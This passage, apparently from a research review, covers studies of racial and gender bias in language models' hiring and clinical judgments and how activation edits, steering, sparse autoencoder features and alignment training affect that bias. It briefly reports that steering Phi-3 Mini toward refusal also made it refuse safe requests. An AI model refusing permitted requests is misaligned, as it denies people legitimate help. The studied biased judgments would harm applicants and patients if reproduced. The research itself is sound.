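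They suspected that diversity language in Meta's text was responsible, perhaps in combination with the anti-bias instructions. But when they deleted every phrase about diversity, gaps of similar size remained in all three commercial models. The bias ran in the same direction with a description of the software company Palantir and a job in Texas, although that text does mention a wide range of backgrounds. The filtered Meta prompt still named the company, so the models could have drawn on what they had learned about Meta elsewhere.

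A company's name and location may not be enough to produce a large racial gap, though. Gao and colleagues' prompts also included the employer's name and city but did not describe its culture, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a racial gap of only 0.4 points. Karvonen and Marks measured a gap of more than 8 points in a preview version of the same model. The two studies used different résumés and jobs as well, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the description matters.

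### Written reasoning and the "top 10%" rule

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial gap shrink. Karvonen and Marks describe the result as no measurable bias, but this fits some models better than others. Averaged over the four instructions, Gemini's gap was 0.1 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 2.4 and GPT-4o's was 3.8. (The researchers used the older Claude here, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the rule they added next.)

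That rule was to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. With it, the gap rose to 7.4 points for Gemini and 7.8 for Claude. GPT-4o's racial gap hardly changed, at 4.6 points, but its gender gap doubled from 3.8 to 7.8. The rule doesn't mention race or gender, but it makes the model more selective, and GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to 20%.

None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender as a factor. Karvonen and Marks checked more than 1,000 responses by searching for keywords and having GPT-4o review the responses. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was further trained to reason, on 63 résumés where changing the name and pronouns changed the decision. In one case, Claude accepted Tamika Williams because her government and military skills would transfer to the company. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was in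 government and the military.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks used open models, whose activations they could change. They calculated race and gender directions from a simple synthetic dataset on which the models were already unbiased. For each direction, they divided each number in d by its standard deviation, then scaled the result to length 1. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along both directions, at every token and in every layer. Dividing by the standard deviations can change the direction of d, so unlike LEACE, the edit does not guarantee that the two groups end up with the same average activation.

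The table gives racial gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means a gap in favour of Black applicants. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model | Gap, plain prompt | Gap, Meta text | Gap, Meta text with edit | Acceptance with Meta text, before and after edit | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 80%, 79% | −0.5 |
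| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 54%, 67% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83%, 87% | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 40%, 33% | −0.1 |

The edit also worked in a setting different from the synthetic data. Karvonen and Marks removed names and signalled race only through colleges, some of them historically Black. The average gaps reached up to 7.6 points, and editing the directions calculated from names reduced them to below 2.5 points. A prompt that combined General Motors' company text with the top 10% rule gave a similar result.

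The average gap stayed below 2.5 points in every test, but some individual prompts produced larger gaps. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. Those two gaps partly cancel in the average, which was 0.7. An employer would use only one prompt, so the largest gap is more relevant than the average.

Acceptance rates also changed, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to correcting bias. That explanation doesn't fit Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, it accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants on average. Raising the White rate to match the Black rate would have increased overall acceptance by about 5 points. The actual increase was more than 13 points, so the edit must have made the model more lenient towards everyone. Gemma-2 27B gives clearer evidence that the edit reduces bias, because its gap almost disappeared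 while its acceptance rate barely changed, but the gap was only 2 points to begin with.

Simple ablation worked in early tests on Gemma-2 and Mistral, but severely damaged the Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the cause. If both groups' averages are far from zero, as in the example with positions 10 and 5, ablation moves every activation a long way in every layer.

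### Random directions as a control

An edit can close a gap between racial groups by removing race information or by disrupting the model's decision. Comparing it with edits to random directions helps to show which happened. Nguyen and Tan tested random subspaces, with the mixed results described above. Karvonen and Marks compared their edit with anti-bias prompts but report no results for random directions.

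Some random directions make better controls than others. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a direction chosen at random is almost perpendicular to anything meaningful, so an edit along it may do nothing. *SteerCheck* (2026) also describes random directions among the eight along which activations vary most. Its third kind of random direction keeps the original prompt pairs but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. For race, this would produce a direction from the same names and résumés without the consistent link to group. Such a direction can still overlap with the real one by chance, so a researcher needs many.

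*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares directions from contrasting prompts with three controls: random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and random directions that disturb unrelated prompts equally. Only the directions from contrasting prompts clearly affected the behaviour. This is some reassurance about steering in general, but it doesn't show that any of these directions is the model's only representation of the behaviour. The experiments did not concern hiring bias, so they can't replace the missing control.

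It would also help to compare the edited model with the unedited model when the latter is given résumés without names. If the edit removes only information about the applicant's group, the two should accept roughly the same applicants. This comparison could have shown whether Gemma-3 12B's higher acceptance rate was a return to how it judges résumés without names or a side effect of the edit.

No one appears to have repeated the affine edit on models released in 2026. In the closest follow-up, Fuentes and Mueller used a modified version of the hiring task with 111 résumés and three older models. They steered the models along an expertise direction instead of removing race or gender. Increasing Gemma-2-2B's activations along this direction raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and decreasing them lowered it to 25%. The prompts included a job role but no company description, and they found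 no significant difference in hiring rates between groups. This agrees with Karvonen and Marks's result for plain prompts but doesn't test their main result.

In the same experiment, steering Llama-3-8B strongly downward along the expertise direction cut the hiring rate from 95% to 41%. Yet among ordinary résumés, the candidates the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Steering can therefore mislead, because this direction can change decisions even though natural differences along it don't seem to explain who gets hired.

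### Why the two studies disagree

Nguyen and Tan conclude that a universal representation of race has yet to be found, while Karvonen and Marks report an edit that worked in every setting they tried. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure bias. Nguyen and Tan count every profile on which the races get different decisions. Karvonen and Marks measure the gap in outcomes between groups, so differences that favour opposite groups cancel out. In Gemma's hiring decisions, race averaging lowered Nguyen and Tan's score by only 38%, but it would have counted as a success by Karvonen and Marks's measure, because the gap went from 7.5 points in favour of White applicants to 1.5 points in favour of Black applicants.

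The edits also differed. Nguyen and Tan trained a subspace of hundreds of dimensions on the model's own decisions and edited one layer at the last token. Karvonen and Marks calculated two directions from averages, without using the model's decisions, and edited every layer and token. A trained subspace can fit details of one prompt format, and after a single edit, later layers can still recover the name from earlier tokens. But Karvonen and Marks tested only résumé screening for IT jobs, on models at least four times as large. Running their affine edit on Gemma 2B in the admissions task would show whether the method or the model explains the difference.

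The direction of bias also differed, but less than the headline results suggest. Gemma 2B favoured White over Black applicants in both tasks, but Llama 3.2 3B hired 66% of Black applicants and 50% of White ones, the same direction of bias that Karvonen and Marks found. Gemma's preference reversed when Nguyen and Tan changed how the admissions prompt signalled race. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, Gemma admitted 57% of Black applicants and only 19% of White ones.

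Newer models mostly favour Black and female candidates. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White and male applicants, and ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women. Their prompts contained no anti-bias instruction, so the preference that Karvonen and Marks found can arise without one. Alignment training is a likelier source. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found much larger advantages for female and Black candidates in aligned models than in their pretrained-only versions. But Gemma 2B is an aligned model from 2024, so neither alignment nor release date is enough to predict the direction of the bias. Its small size and the very short profiles may also matter.

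### What removing the direction leaves unexplained

If the control experiments come out as expected, Karvonen and Marks's results mean the gap depends on information along the race and gender directions. This rules out, for example, the explanation that the models react only to the length or rarity of names, since the edit also worked when colleges were the only signal.

The edit does not show why company details made the models use information about race, because all three candidate explanations predict that it will close the gap with the company text and change almost nothing without it. The company text may make the model represent race, or it may make the model use a representation it already has. In either case, the edit removes that information. Later components may instead cancel the effect of race with the plain prompt but not with the company text, in which case the edit removes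 the effect before it reaches them.

Editing every token also changes the activations for the company description, which might itself have a position along the race direction. The gap could then close because the model processes the description differently, even if information about the name remains. Researchers could separate these effects by editing only the name tokens, then only the description tokens, and comparing the gaps.

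Steering could help distinguish the explanations if researchers steered by the same amount in both contexts. Suppose the two names in a pair are 2 units apart along the race direction with either prompt, and adding one unit at the last token moves the margin by 0.02 with the plain prompt and 0.3 with the company text. The model then represents race equally in both contexts but responds to it more strongly with the company text. If one unit moves the margin equally in both contexts, but the names are 0.2 units apart with the plain prompt and 3 with the company text, the difference lies in how strongly the model represents race. To detect suppression, researchers would have to steer at successive layers and look for an effect on the margin that later layers undo.

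The answer would also affect the choice of remedy. Removing race information makes sense if the model uses it to favour one group, but could do harm if the model needs it to avoid a stereotype. *Aligned but Blind* reports a case where adding race information reduced bias.

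## Sparse autoencoder features: finding and switching off race and gender features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active items, called features, from a large dictionary. It needs no labels, whereas calculating a race direction requires prompts already labelled by group. Some features are active mainly on text about a race or gender, and researchers can switch those off to see whether a biased answer changes.

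### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write as

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a list a, which says how active each feature is. The function σ sets negative and often also small values to zero, so most features are inactive on any one token. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value in a, to get x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise a loss, which *SteerRM* (2026) gives as

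loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ |a_i|

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises a large total of feature activity. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can copy x perfectly by combining 3 units of (1, 0) with 4 units of (0, 1), or by using 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) alone. If λ is 0.1, the second term is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If activations along (0.6, 0.8) mostly occur in text about one nationality, that feature may come to represent the nationality. But the loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, and many match no concept a person would recognise.

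To remove a feature, researchers set its value to zero before decoding. This changes nothing on tokens where the feature was already inactive, whereas ablating a direction changes nearly every activation. An SAE could therefore provide direct evidence about whether the model registers race, if a race feature were active in a context with a large racial gap in output and inactive in one without. But an SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that their SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. Researchers can't use the SAE's features to find or remove any information about race in the missing part.

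### Features that detect a group and features that change the answer

With thousands of features to choose from, researchers need a way to find the ones that matter for a given bias. One way is correlation. They run many prompts, and look for features whose activity rises and falls with the presence of a group. The other is attribution, which looks for features whose removal changes the answer. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, define a feature's effect as

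effect = log p(answer) − log p(answer with the feature set to 0)

They estimate this with integrated gradients, which resembles attribution patching but averages the gradient over several points between the original value and the altered one. In the earlier example, where attribution patching gave −1.1 instead of −0.1, the gradient is 1 for the first eleventh of the path from 0.1 to −1 and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 1/11, so integrated gradients would give about −0.1, the true change.

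Correlation and attribution can select very different features. Arad and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on the word "primary". When they strongly amplified it, the model repeated the word "school", as if it had just read "primary", instead of writing about primary things. Amplifying another feature made the model write fluently about hair, though that feature was not especially active on words about hair.

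They gave 100 random features in each layer an input score and an output score. A feature's input score is high if the tokens that activate it match the words its direction promotes. Its output score is high if increasing the feature's activation makes the model more likely to produce those words. Few features scored high on both. Most output scores were near zero in the first half of the layers, and most input scores were near zero in the last third.

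Selecting features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, selection raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the researchers' rerun without selection. The scores with selection were about three times those in an earlier study, but selection explains only part of that difference, because the rerun also beat the earlier study.

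### A profession classifier and Claude 3 Sonnet

Marks and colleagues showed early on that removing features could reduce gender bias. They trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, it got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for men, "nurse" for women) 87.4% of the time.

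The researchers used attribution to find 67 features that affected the classifier's accuracy. They read text that activated each one and removed the 55 features that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and the rate at which the classifier's predictions matched gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Further training on the same biased data raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

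The task later proved too easy to show much about SAEs. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a blog post about Marks and colleagues' method, reports that removing just ten features at the embedding layer, where the model looks up each token, gave 85.6% accuracy. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, without an SAE, gave 93.7% for a classifier on layer 1, but only 86.5% on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used. A commenter agreed that deleting words does about as well here, but added that one has to know about a bias to delete the right words, whereas looking through features can reveal a bias that nobody had noticed.

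In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic tested features on a much larger model, its own Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers raised and lowered 29 of the model's millions of features and measured bias with the BBQ benchmark. The model's general knowledge held up fairly well within a moderate range of steering strengths, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

The effects of changing a feature were hard to predict from the text that activated it. Raising a feature that was active on discussions of gender bias from the bottom to the top of the moderate range increased the gender bias score by 10%, but also the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did. The most useful features were not about any group. Raising one of them, for "multiple perspectives and balance", reduced age bias by 17% and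 disability bias by 7%, although the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. The researchers estimated each answer from ten samples, so the smaller effects may be noise.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found worse side effects when researchers used features to make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests. The model also refused more safe requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question in those tests, so refusals cannot explain the lower scores.

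### A feature for Black patients

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They ran hospital discharge summaries of Black and White patients through each model, recorded every feature's highest activity in each summary, and trained a classifier to predict race from these values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature was active on the term "African American". Used alone, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

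This feature was also active on mentions of conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More worryingly, it was active on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

They found these associations by reading the clinical text that activated the feature. Existing labels, which came from general text, were often misleading. One feature labelled "vehicle maintenance" was active on heart valve replacements, and one labelled "highway development" was active on blood vessels, presumably because highways and blood vessels can both have a "bypass".

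Next, they raised the Black feature while each model read a summary of a hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Over 500 summaries, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising the features for White patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. They had prompted each model to state the patient's race first, and with the Black feature raised, the smaller model wrote that the patient was Black in 100% of cases and the larger one in 78%. Yet none of the reasoning that followed mentioned race, much as in the hiring studies. In one example, the model instead cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

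These increases probably overstate the effect of race itself. A feature that is active on gunshot wounds and incarceration may carry information about violence, so raising it could suggest that the patient is violent as well as Black. The researchers also used 100 other summaries to choose how much to raise the feature, based on the share of "yes" answers divided by perplexity, which favours settings that produce many "yes" answers. The comparison with White patients is also imperfect because it used features in later layers. In the middle layers, the features for "white" were also active on phrases such as "white blood cell".

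Removing the Black feature worked well when the models invented patients. Ahsan and Wallace asked for 500 short case descriptions for each of three conditions that strongly activated the feature, and counted how many of the patients were Black:

| Condition | Model | Original | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the Black feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
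| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They then tried two tasks closer to clinical work. In one, the models read a real summary and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. In the other, they read a case from a test called Q-Pain and decided whether to offer pain relief. Each case had a Black and a White version. The researchers scored answers by the margin between "yes" and "no". They removed seven race features from the smaller model and nine from the larger.

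| Task | Model | Black score minus White score | Reduction in this difference after removal | Change in the score itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | none | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 0.05 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 2B | 0.17 | none | 0.01% |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | none | 0.3% |

The percentages in the last column measure the change in the whole yes-or-no score, most of which has nothing to do with race. If the score were 10, a change of 3% would be 0.3, which is larger than four of the five racial differences. The reduction in the racial difference is a better measure of bias. It was about a tenth for fibroids and a sixth for high blood pressure, and there was no reduction in the other three tasks. Removing race features in five consecutive layers did no better. Telling the model not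 to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tasks, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making "yes" more likely for White patients.

### Race, gender and education in lists of professions

Ahsan and Wallace selected their race features by what activated them. Shan and Mueller compared this approach with attribution, and tested whether a model could lose a stereotype without losing the ability to recognise a group. They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or eight professions and asked it to write a race, a gender or a level of education after each. For names they measured accuracy. For professions they measured how far the model's labels were from a reference distribution:

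KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c))

P(c) is the share of answers with label c, and R(c) is that label's share in the reference. For race and gender, every label has an equal share in the reference. With two genders and logarithms to base 2, KL is 0 if the model labels a profession female half the time, 0.53 if it does so 90% of the time, and 1 if it always does.

The researchers found features on either the name task or the profession task, and removed the top 100 per layer:

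| Features removed | Chosen by | Accuracy on names | Profession bias (KL) | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, race tasks | | 94.9% | 0.910 | |
| Race, from names | attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Race, from names | correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Race, from professions | attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 | −23.1% |
| Race, from professions | correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 | +11.1% |
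| None, gender tasks | | 87.3% | 0.686 | |
| Gender, from names | attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Gender, from names | correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 | −4.4% |
| Gender, from professions | attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 | −3.5% |
| Gender, from professions | correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 | +0.6% |

For race, switching off features found by attribution reduced the stereotypes with little loss of name recognition, while switching off features found by correlation made the stereotypes worse. For gender, the best result was a small average reduction in bias. Bias fell by 0.59 for "cook" and by 0.54 each for "CEO" and "supervisor". If the average weights all 41 professions equally, these three account for nearly all of the reduction.

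For education, by contrast, removing attribution features raised the bias score by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969, while removing correlation features lowered it by 30.7%, to 1.172. Without the attribution features, the model gave only one common answer, an effect Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. For example, it had assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25%, but after the removal it assigned them a bachelor's every time.

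The education scores also mean something different, because they compare the model's answers with the distribution of education among American workers in each profession. A lower score should therefore mean more realistic answers, but this doesn't hold for every profession. After correlation features were removed, the model gave lawyers a doctoral-level degree 43% of the time, down from 100%, although American lawyers normally need one.

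Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes depend on mechanisms separate from those that recognise groups. The race results partly support this, since the stereotypes shrank and name recognition survived. But the features with the highest attribution were active on dates, programming syntax and technical language. Shan and Mueller interpret these features as signs of formality that the model associates with competence, and so with certain groups. The features might instead help the model follow the strict list format the prompts required. Removing attribution features raised the perplexity of the output by 30% on average, which is consistent with this second explanation. However, the rise was only 3.4% for the race features found on names.

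The results also depended on the format. When the model had to write the label before the profession, every method of removing race features increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names. The question was the same in both formats, so this is evidence that features involved in a bias in one context may not be the ones to remove in another.

Results were more encouraging on Winogender, a test on ordinary sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On the 240 sentences that go against a stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% when the features chosen by attribution were removed, and to 78.6% when those chosen by correlation were removed. Removing only the features that both methods chose gave 78.3%, and removing only those unique to attribution gave 78.9%. The methods therefore performed about equally well, with a difference of about three sentences between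 the best and worst sets. None of the four sets was chosen at random, so removing many other features might have helped as much.

### Why removing race features changed so little

Switching off features made a large difference in the biographies and the invented patients, but almost none in the clinical judgments. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model represents race in a few places in a simple task, but across many clinical concepts in a complex one. The Black feature is active on "cocaine", which is consistent with this.

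In their mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann reversed decisions with a large push along a race direction, but they could not find SAE features for race. They ranked features in four layers by how much their activity differed between Black and White names, and the top features had no evident connection with race. They suggest that the information is spread over many features, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 features is too small to isolate it. Because they searched only by correlation, they may also have missed features that affect decisions without differing much between the groups.

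Information can be spread over many features and still lie along one direction, because a direction can combine small contributions from each of them. Suppose that 100 features each add 0.005 to a racial difference of 0.5. Removing nine of them would reduce the difference by only 0.045, while removing their combined direction could eliminate it. This may partly explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit, which used directions calculated from group averages, did work on realistic hiring prompts.

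The clinical tasks also differ from the invented cases in whether the model writes the patient's race. When a model invents a patient, it writes the race, so removing a feature that promotes the words "African American" makes those words less likely. In a clinical judgment, the race is already in the record and the model answers "yes" or "no", so a feature could control what the model writes about race without much affecting that answer. Most of Shan and Mueller's tasks resemble the invented cases because the model's answer is the name of a group.

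Ahsan and Wallace may therefore have removed the wrong features. They chose features by descriptions of the text that activated them, which Arad and colleagues found to be a poor guide to a feature's effect on output. They also used layer 12 of 26 in one model and layer 20 of 42 in the other, just before the midpoint of each, where output scores tend to be low. The Black feature is evidently an exception, since raising it made the models write that patients were Black. But even a high output score would not show that a feature affects a diagnosis, because the score only measures whether the feature promotes its own associated words. Ahsan and Wallace estimated each race feature's effect on the yes-or-no score, the largest of which was about 0.07, but they did not use such estimates to search the rest of the dictionary.

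Removing more features of the same kind might not help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that using more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering, because some had little effect and others steered the model in the wrong direction.

Researchers could help decide between the two explanations by applying attribution to the racial difference itself. They would rank every feature by how much it contributes to the difference in scores between the Black and White versions of one record. If removing a handful of features closed most of the gap in new records, the features chosen originally were probably the wrong ones. If it took hundreds, and most of them represented symptoms and treatments, race would be spread through clinical concepts. Removing those features could then make the model worse at medicine. If they were kept,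 someone would have to judge whether each clinical concept was a proxy for race, as Ahsan and Wallace point out.

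## Comparing models before and after alignment training

Developers of open models often release both a base model, which has only been pretrained, and an aligned model, which is the same network after alignment training. If the two models' outputs differ on the same prompt pair, alignment training must have caused the difference. Editing directions or features in a single model cannot show which stage of training produced a bias, because the edit would affect a bias from either stage.

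### Two versions with the same pretraining

To learn whether alignment made the outcome gap depend on context, a researcher needs the gap in both contexts from both versions:

effect of alignment = (gap in c2 − gap in c1, aligned model) − (gap in c2 − gap in c1, base model)

Suppose the aligned model's gap is ten points in c2 and one in c1, while the base model's is three in c2 and two in c1. The gap is then nine points larger in c2 than in c1 for the aligned model, but one point larger for the base model, so alignment accounts for eight of the nine points.

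Base models are bad at most tasks that involve instructions, which weakens the comparison. Wang and colleagues had ten pairs of base and aligned models choose between job applicants whose résumés stated their race, gender and disability status. The base models' choices barely depended on qualifications. Alignment multiplied the weight on being Black by about five, always in the applicant's favour on average, but it also multiplied the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to qualifications, the weight on race grew by only 13% to 53%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from training that made the choices less random, rather than from anything the models learned about race.

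*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines models that change their answer because of a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. Four of the five base models did this on only 0.2% to 4% as many pairs as their aligned versions. As the paper acknowledges, alignment could have created a bias, or it could have made the models more responsive to instructions in general.

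### Word associations in Llama 3

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues used this design to study why an aligned model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still follow it in an association task. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, guilt and unpleasant qualities. In the implicit prompts, they gave the model two words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", and told it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how much it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet".

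The score for explicit prompts is the percentage of prompts on which the model endorsed the stereotype, so an unbiased model scores 0%. The score for implicit prompts is the percentage on which the model assigned "black" to the negative word. The model had to assign "black" to one of the two words, so an unbiased model scores 50%.

| Llama 3 70B | Base | Aligned | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
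| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the stereotype on explicit prompts but made it much stronger on implicit ones. The implicit result depended on the words "black" and "white". When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced them, the aligned model gave the Black name the negative word only 38.5% of the time, a bias in the opposite direction. When the prompt said to treat black and white only as colours, the model gave "black" the negative word 93.6% of the time, about the same as without that instruction. Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model interprets the words as colours when they appear on their own.

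Other factors may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The base model's 49.6% is about what random agreement would produce, so the fall to 8.1% may partly reflect the model learning to answer such questions at all. The researchers matched the prompts closely in length and word order, but one explicit wording mentions "black people" and "white people", while its implicit counterpart has only "black" and "white". The explicit prompts were therefore sometimes clearer about race as well as more direct.

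No one appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models, and related studies find smaller changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, also studied Llama models and found that alignment reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias roughly stable. Their implicit test for race used Black and White names, which a model can't mistake for colours, so the lack of an increase fits Sun and colleagues' explanation.

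Yahia and colleagues measured sentence preferences, which don't depend on the model following instructions. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly after alignment in all three of their small model families. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Most of OLMo 2 1B's bias had appeared within the first 7% of pretraining. Alignment seems to have little effect on these underlying preferences, so the jump from 64.1% to 91.4% probably results more from how the aligned model interprets the question.

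### Does "black" mean a race or a colour?

To see how the model represented the words, Sun and colleagues adapted patching:

1. Run the model on an association prompt and save its activation at "black" or "white" in one layer.
2. Ask the model, in a separate prompt, whether a placeholder word refers to race or color. The placeholder was "something", which made the two answers about equally likely.
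3. Run that question again with the saved activation in place of the placeholder's, and record how the probabilities of the two answers change.
4. Repeat for every layer and average the changes.

The result is what they call a race-blind score:

race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

For example, if the patch raises the probability of "color" from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers that of "race" from 0.30 to 0.26, the score is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. A positive score means that the saved activation is read as a colour, and a negative score means that it is read as a race. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B:

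| Words in the prompt | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| Black and White names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |
| "black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |

In the aligned model, the bare words in implicit prompts scored almost exactly the same as words that the prompt described as colours, while names scored strongly negative. This is good evidence that the aligned model treats the bare words as colours in this task.

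The evidence that alignment caused this is much weaker. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's scores, all close to zero, as awareness of both meanings. But the base model also scored close to zero on names, which clearly suggest race, and on words that the prompt described as colours. A working test should give different scores in those two cases. The base model may be poor at answering the question about the placeholder. If so, its scores are weak evidence of how it represents "black".

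The researchers also had the models describe their own activations in words, which is how they measured the 74.4% drop in mentions of race on implicit prompts. On explicit prompts, the average number of race-related descriptions fell by 60%, from about 130 to 52. The same model holds the activation and writes the description, so training that makes it less likely to write about race could lower both counts without changing how it represents the words.

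### Adding race information

If the aligned model is biased because it doesn't register race, making it register race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tried this in two ways on the aligned Llama 3 8B.

The researchers first saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them at the same words in the implicit prompts, in ten consecutive layers at a time. The average implicit bias score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The association with weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%, with negative qualities from 100% to 75%, and with guilt from 100% to 82.5%. Insertions in early layers lowered the score most, and those that began after layer 18 had little or no effect.

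A model would also score 50% if the edit had damaged it so badly that it answered at random. Sun and colleagues report no control in which they inserted activations from an unrelated phrase, so damage could explain some of the fall. Testing the edited model on pairs with a known answer would help to check this. If it still matches "petal" with "flower" and "engine" with "car", it can still do the task.

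Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, training small additions to its weights on 431 examples in which an ambiguous sentence about black and white led to a statement about race. The implicit score fell to 42.4% when they trained only the first 20 of the 32 layers, and was 58.7% when they trained only the last 12. They count the lower score as better, but the unbiased score is 50%, and the two results are 7.6 and 8.7 points away from it. Training the early layers therefore worked only slightly better, even though there were more of them.

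The fine-tuning may also have taught the model the desired answer directly. One training input is a question about whether white and black receive the same consideration at work. A typical output states that White and Black employees experience workplace policies differently because of uneven enforcement and corporate bias. A model trained on such text learns that "black" can mean a race, but it also learns to respond to these words by discussing discrimination. After training, some versions often avoided the question. The model trained on its last layers gave a positive statement without an answer in 17.4% of responses, compared with 0.7% before training and 3.7% for the version trained on its early layers. Training on neutral statements about race, such as how a census records it, would teach the model the racial meaning without also teaching it to discuss discrimination.

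### Does registering race trigger safer behaviour?

Sun and colleagues propose that an aligned model's safeguards against racial stereotypes activate only when the model represents race. When it represents "black" as a colour instead, the safeguards do not suppress the stereotypes. This would explain how the same model can be biased in one context and unbiased in another.

However, the researchers did not measure any safeguard. They observed that race was less visible in the activations and that the answers were more biased, and inferred that safeguards had not been triggered. They also ran the patching and both interventions on the 8B model, which endorsed 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes even after alignment. The main evidence that safeguards exist is that the 70B model endorsed only 8.1%, so the researchers looked for what triggers safeguards in a model that mostly lacked them. Fine-tuning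 did lower the 8B model's explicit score, to between 0.5% and 15.1%, but the examples may again have taught it what to say.

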